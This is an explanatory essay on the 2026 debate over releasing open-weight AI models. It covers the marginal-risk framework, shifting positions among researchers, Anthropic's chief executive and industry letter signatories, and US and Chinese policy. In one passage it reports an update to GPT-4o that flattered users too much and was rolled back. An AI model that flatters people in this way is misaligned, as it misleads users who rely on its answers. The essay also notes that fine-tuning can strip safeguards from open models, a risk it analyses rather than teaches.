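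Another part of the framework reintroduces the moving baseline, because it sets the amount of testing by comparing a model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most testing, one that equals them gets standard evaluation, and one well below them gets lighter measures. Suppose one developer releases a model equal to the best closed models today, and another releases a model just as capable as the first two years later, when closed models have moved far ahead. The later model would qualify for lighter measures although it could do just as much harm. That may be reasonable if the earlier model is still in circulation, but then only the red lines and the periodic review would limit the total risk.

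Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. It took place in August, three months before they published the framework, so it illustrates one of their recommendations but doesn't apply the whole procedure. They give no example of a developer carrying out the cumulative review.

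## How have the framework's authors, its critics and governments changed their positions?

Few of the people who argued about open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 have reversed their conclusions, but several have changed their reasons. The framework's lead authors remain sceptical of restrictions. In 2024 they argued that nobody had shown how much risk open releases added. By 2026 they argued that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about powerful open models but says he has never wanted to ban them. The US government considered measures against Chinese open models in 2026 and then tightened its chip controls, while China continued to let its companies publish weights.

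### The framework's authors turn to resilience

The 2024 paper took no position on whether a developer should release a given model. In April 2025, two of its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommended that governments build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, and reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their examples of nonproliferation included a ban on open-weight models.

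Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could enforce such limits, because many organisations already know how to train capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. They also thought the limits would make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect many products at once, and governments that trusted the limits might neglect other defences. They used phishing to argue that those defences should sit outside the model. A mail filter can look for suspicious patterns, while a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

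Their support for open release had conditions. They placed open release among the policies that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advised governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. On cybersecurity, they thought that better tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting the tools would backfire unless that changed.

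They still found marginal risk useful, mainly for showing researchers what kind of evidence would help policymakers. But they also agreed with Marchant and Stevens, two scholars of technology governance, that analysing risks in advance suits AI poorly because the risks are hard to identify before deployment. That view is hard to reconcile with using marginal risk as a procedure that analysts run before each release. It fits better with using marginal risk to organise evidence rather than as a test for approving new models.

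Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. They conceded that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. This is a clear change in emphasis, because the low-risk verdict of 2024 had assumed that better models would not dramatically change that balance.

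Their view of restrictions changed less. They argued that nonproliferation could delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Preventing the spread for longer would take increasingly intrusive rules, such as licences for new models and limits on access even to closed ones. They did accept some milder measures, saying that testing models before deployment could give defenders time to prepare and that restricting access might help in the short run.

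A few months can be valuable if defenders use them, as the participants in Project Glasswing did. Kapoor and Narayanan called such schemes important but insufficient, because many poorly defended organisations would still need help. They wanted AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and small businesses, bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products, and better screening of synthetic biology orders.

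They acknowledge a weakness in their alternative, which is that governments have so far done little to build resilience. They blame slow policymaking, and argue that restrictions look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone. But even if resilience is the better policy, a hospital that has had no help with its defences is no safer. The case against restrictions therefore depends partly on whether governments invest in resilience.

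Rishi Bommasani, the other lead author of the 2024 paper, joined them in November. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They say they are looking beyond nonproliferation and training models to behave safely because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They now treat wide availability as something society has to plan for, whereas in 2024 they asked what risk an open release would add.

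### Joint work with earlier critics

Bommasani has also worked with researchers from the other side of the 2023 debate. He and three of his co-authors on the 2024 framework, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson, contributed to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). So did Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on the dangers of releasing highly capable models, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

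The group agreed that open models bring real benefits, including wider research and less concentrated power, and that they could soon cross critical capability thresholds. They also agreed that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering harder. They used two OpenAI releases to illustrate the problem of recall. When an update to the closed GPT-4o was too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with the open gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

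In the joint paper, Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems, such as how to filter training data in many languages and how to trace what people do with a model after release. Several come from the properties that Kapoor and colleagues listed in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked for evidence of risk, while Casper and colleagues ask researchers to build protections before the thresholds are reached.

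The joint paper does not cover regulation, so it does not show that Seger has given up her earlier concerns or that Bommasani now supports restrictions. Neither change is on record. There is also no recorded change of position by Gopal and colleagues, who argued in 2023 against spreading the weights of highly capable models, or by Percy Liang, another author of the 2024 framework. Stella Biderman has since helped to test whether filtered training data makes open models safer. Her organisation, EleutherAI, signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026, but this does not establish her personal view.

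Critics have also adopted some of the framework's terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the idea of marginal risk and raises the question of whether some open models should face special requirements. Tse and colleagues agree that comparing a model with a baseline helps settle disputes, but note that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

Tse and colleagues also draw a stricter conclusion than Kapoor and colleagues did. They want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. They apply this to deliberate misuse and accidents, but not to loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

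### Nathan Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog, has defended open models more directly than the framework's authors. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he argued that people were again turning uncertainty about one model into a general case against open weights. Similar alarms had followed GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both had faded. He also thought the cost of running such a large model would limit who could misuse it. He roughly guessed that running it would take a hundred or so data-centre processors and cost about $10,000 a day.

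However, the threat to computer systems seemed far more tangible to him than the biological fears around GPT-4, and he conceded that cyber abuse might become a "red line" that would make releasing more capable models morally grey. He thought open image generators had already crossed such a line by enabling sexual deepfakes. He wanted researchers to study how well open models kept up in cybersecurity and, if necessary, governments to try to regulate that particular ability.

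That spring Lambert also wrote on Interconnects that he did not expect an open-weight model as capable as Mythos in 2026. He later said that GLM-5.3 reached that level in the summer. Judging by what Epoch AI spent on computing for each Firefox attack, cost was also less of an obstacle than his estimate suggested.

A little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3 came out.

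This evidence does not fully support the claim. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Mozilla and other large developers had spent months fixing flaws that Mythos and similar models had found. Attackers with Mythos in April would have faced software without those fixes. The quiet month after GLM-5.3 could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the delay worked. A month is also a short time for serious attacks to appear, let alone be traced to a model.

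In October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", affected widely used software such as GitLab. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it, but said that he was nervous about it, that he was not a cybersecurity expert, and that "fine" might not be the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software.

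Lambert also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He still thought some warnings went too far, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". One reason he gave for restraint was that an attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

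He has mostly retreated from his earlier position on how much disruption to expect, and he did not call for restrictions on open models. The October disclosures also do not settle the matter, because disclosing a flaw does not show that anyone has used it in an attack.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The most public argument of the year followed the release of Kimi K3 in July. Technology companies feared that the US government would restrict open weights, and they responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies. They include Amazon, AMD, Databricks, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection AI, EleutherAI and Lambert's Interconnects AI, but not Anthropic.

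Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they profit if open models spread. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and signed after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing did not commit either company to publishing its best models.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that prohibition was the wrong response and that protections should address demonstrated harms. Databricks told NTIA in 2024 that developers should be free to release even the most capable models. The wording it signed in 2026 is more careful, though the company may not have changed its mind.

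In the disputed part of the letter, the signatories wrote that open models broaden defensive capability by letting many teams find and repair flaws. They added that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, as it had been for open-source software.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

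The signatories stopped short of claiming that these effects were certain. But Amodei identified a gap in their argument, since a model that helps defenders might help attackers more. Neither side offered measurements, and the record in cybersecurity partly supports both.

Amodei's strongest example was biology. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Developers can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but knowing how a virus works does not immediately protect anyone. Even if open models favour defenders in cybersecurity, they might not in biology. The difficulty of laboratory work weakens the example more for complete novices than for trained people.

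He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime, so a ban would not stop misuse. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies such as his own from competition. He worried most about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights were public.

Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He wanted the test results, not a prior judgment, to determine whether open models carry more risk.

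Amodei said the statement restated views he had long held, and there is no record of him calling for a ban earlier. His critics were not persuaded. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. By contrast, a forum post from early 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, complained that Amodei relied too heavily on training models to behave safely, since anyone can retrain an open model. In July he acknowledged that such safeguards are very difficult to apply to open models.

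### What the US government considered and decided

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open models and not to restrict them for the time being. By 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, the Commerce Department was considering adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their technology without a licence.

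The most abrupt restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The directive worked immediately because Anthropic controlled the servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the episode and notes that export controls meant to reduce the risks of such models have to act somewhere other than the developer's servers.

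Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep offensive abilities from people who would misuse them. Uren's interpretation resembles the reasoning of Kapoor and Narayanan.

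When Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials considered sanctions against Chinese companies they suspected of distilling American models. They also discussed security warnings and limits on government purchasing, measures that would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Opponents of restrictions cited competition as well as safety. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from August, argued that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models.

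Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October the US government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive new policy on the practice. Zhou describes a more scattered response of purchasing bans, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.

A month later the government tightened its controls on computing power. New rules that took effect on 16 November require overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rules also require companies to get additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department said it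 wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing controls by renting American chips abroad.

These rules may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect weights that people can already download. They also affect closed Chinese models as much as open ones. The government's stated reason for them was access to American technology, not the marginal risk of open release. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are closer than these rules to the monitoring that NTIA recommended.

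### China's debate

China's government has encouraged open models but has not promised to allow every future release. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that researchers thought China faced a difficult choice. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought China might decide that models approaching Mythos's abilities were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

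On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and in the same speech called for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Some observers took the remark on openness as a firm commitment to open weights, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

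Because China can stop its companies from publishing weights, Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The later publication of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that officials still allowed releases in the autumn, but does not show how carefully they examined each model.

Open releases win China users and goodwill abroad, and help its start-ups attract money and staff. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next model. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will end China's policy of open release, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible cause.

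Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that at least one Chinese developer has become more cautious. Tse and colleagues attribute the staging to dual-use risks, which arise because the same abilities can be used for both defence and attack. They also report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks and prohibited uses. Neither the staged release nor the recommendation is a government limit on open weights.

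### Where the two sides now agree and differ

The main participants in the 2026 debate agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Amodei, Lambert, Kapoor and Narayanan, and the signatories of the July letter all oppose a general ban on open models. They also accept that some models could do serious harm, and nobody in the debate claims that a developer can recall published weights.

Positions on testing partly overlap. Amodei wants the law to require testing for the most capable models, and Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate hostile fine-tuning before release. Kapoor and Narayanan see value in evaluations before deployment, but their essay discussed voluntary commitments by companies. The letter's signatories support rigorous evaluation, though they mention it as something openness makes possible rather than as a condition for release.

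The disagreement about the burden of proof remains. The July signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a government acts before harm has occurred. Amodei, like Tse and colleagues, wants developers to examine the danger first, because nobody can undo a release. More evidence of attacks would help settle how large the risk is, but not how much evidence a government should need before acting.

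They also differ over how much a delay is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a delay of a few months justifies the powers governments would need to enforce a restriction. Someone who thinks defenders can do a lot in that time will value the delay more, particularly if the restriction applies only to a few dangerous models.

The hardest question is what should happen when an open model fails a safety test. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release if the model crossed one of their red lines. In his July statement, Amodei sets no threshold and does not say whether a failed test would prevent release. If it did, mandatory testing could work much like the licensing system that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose, even though all three reject a ban.
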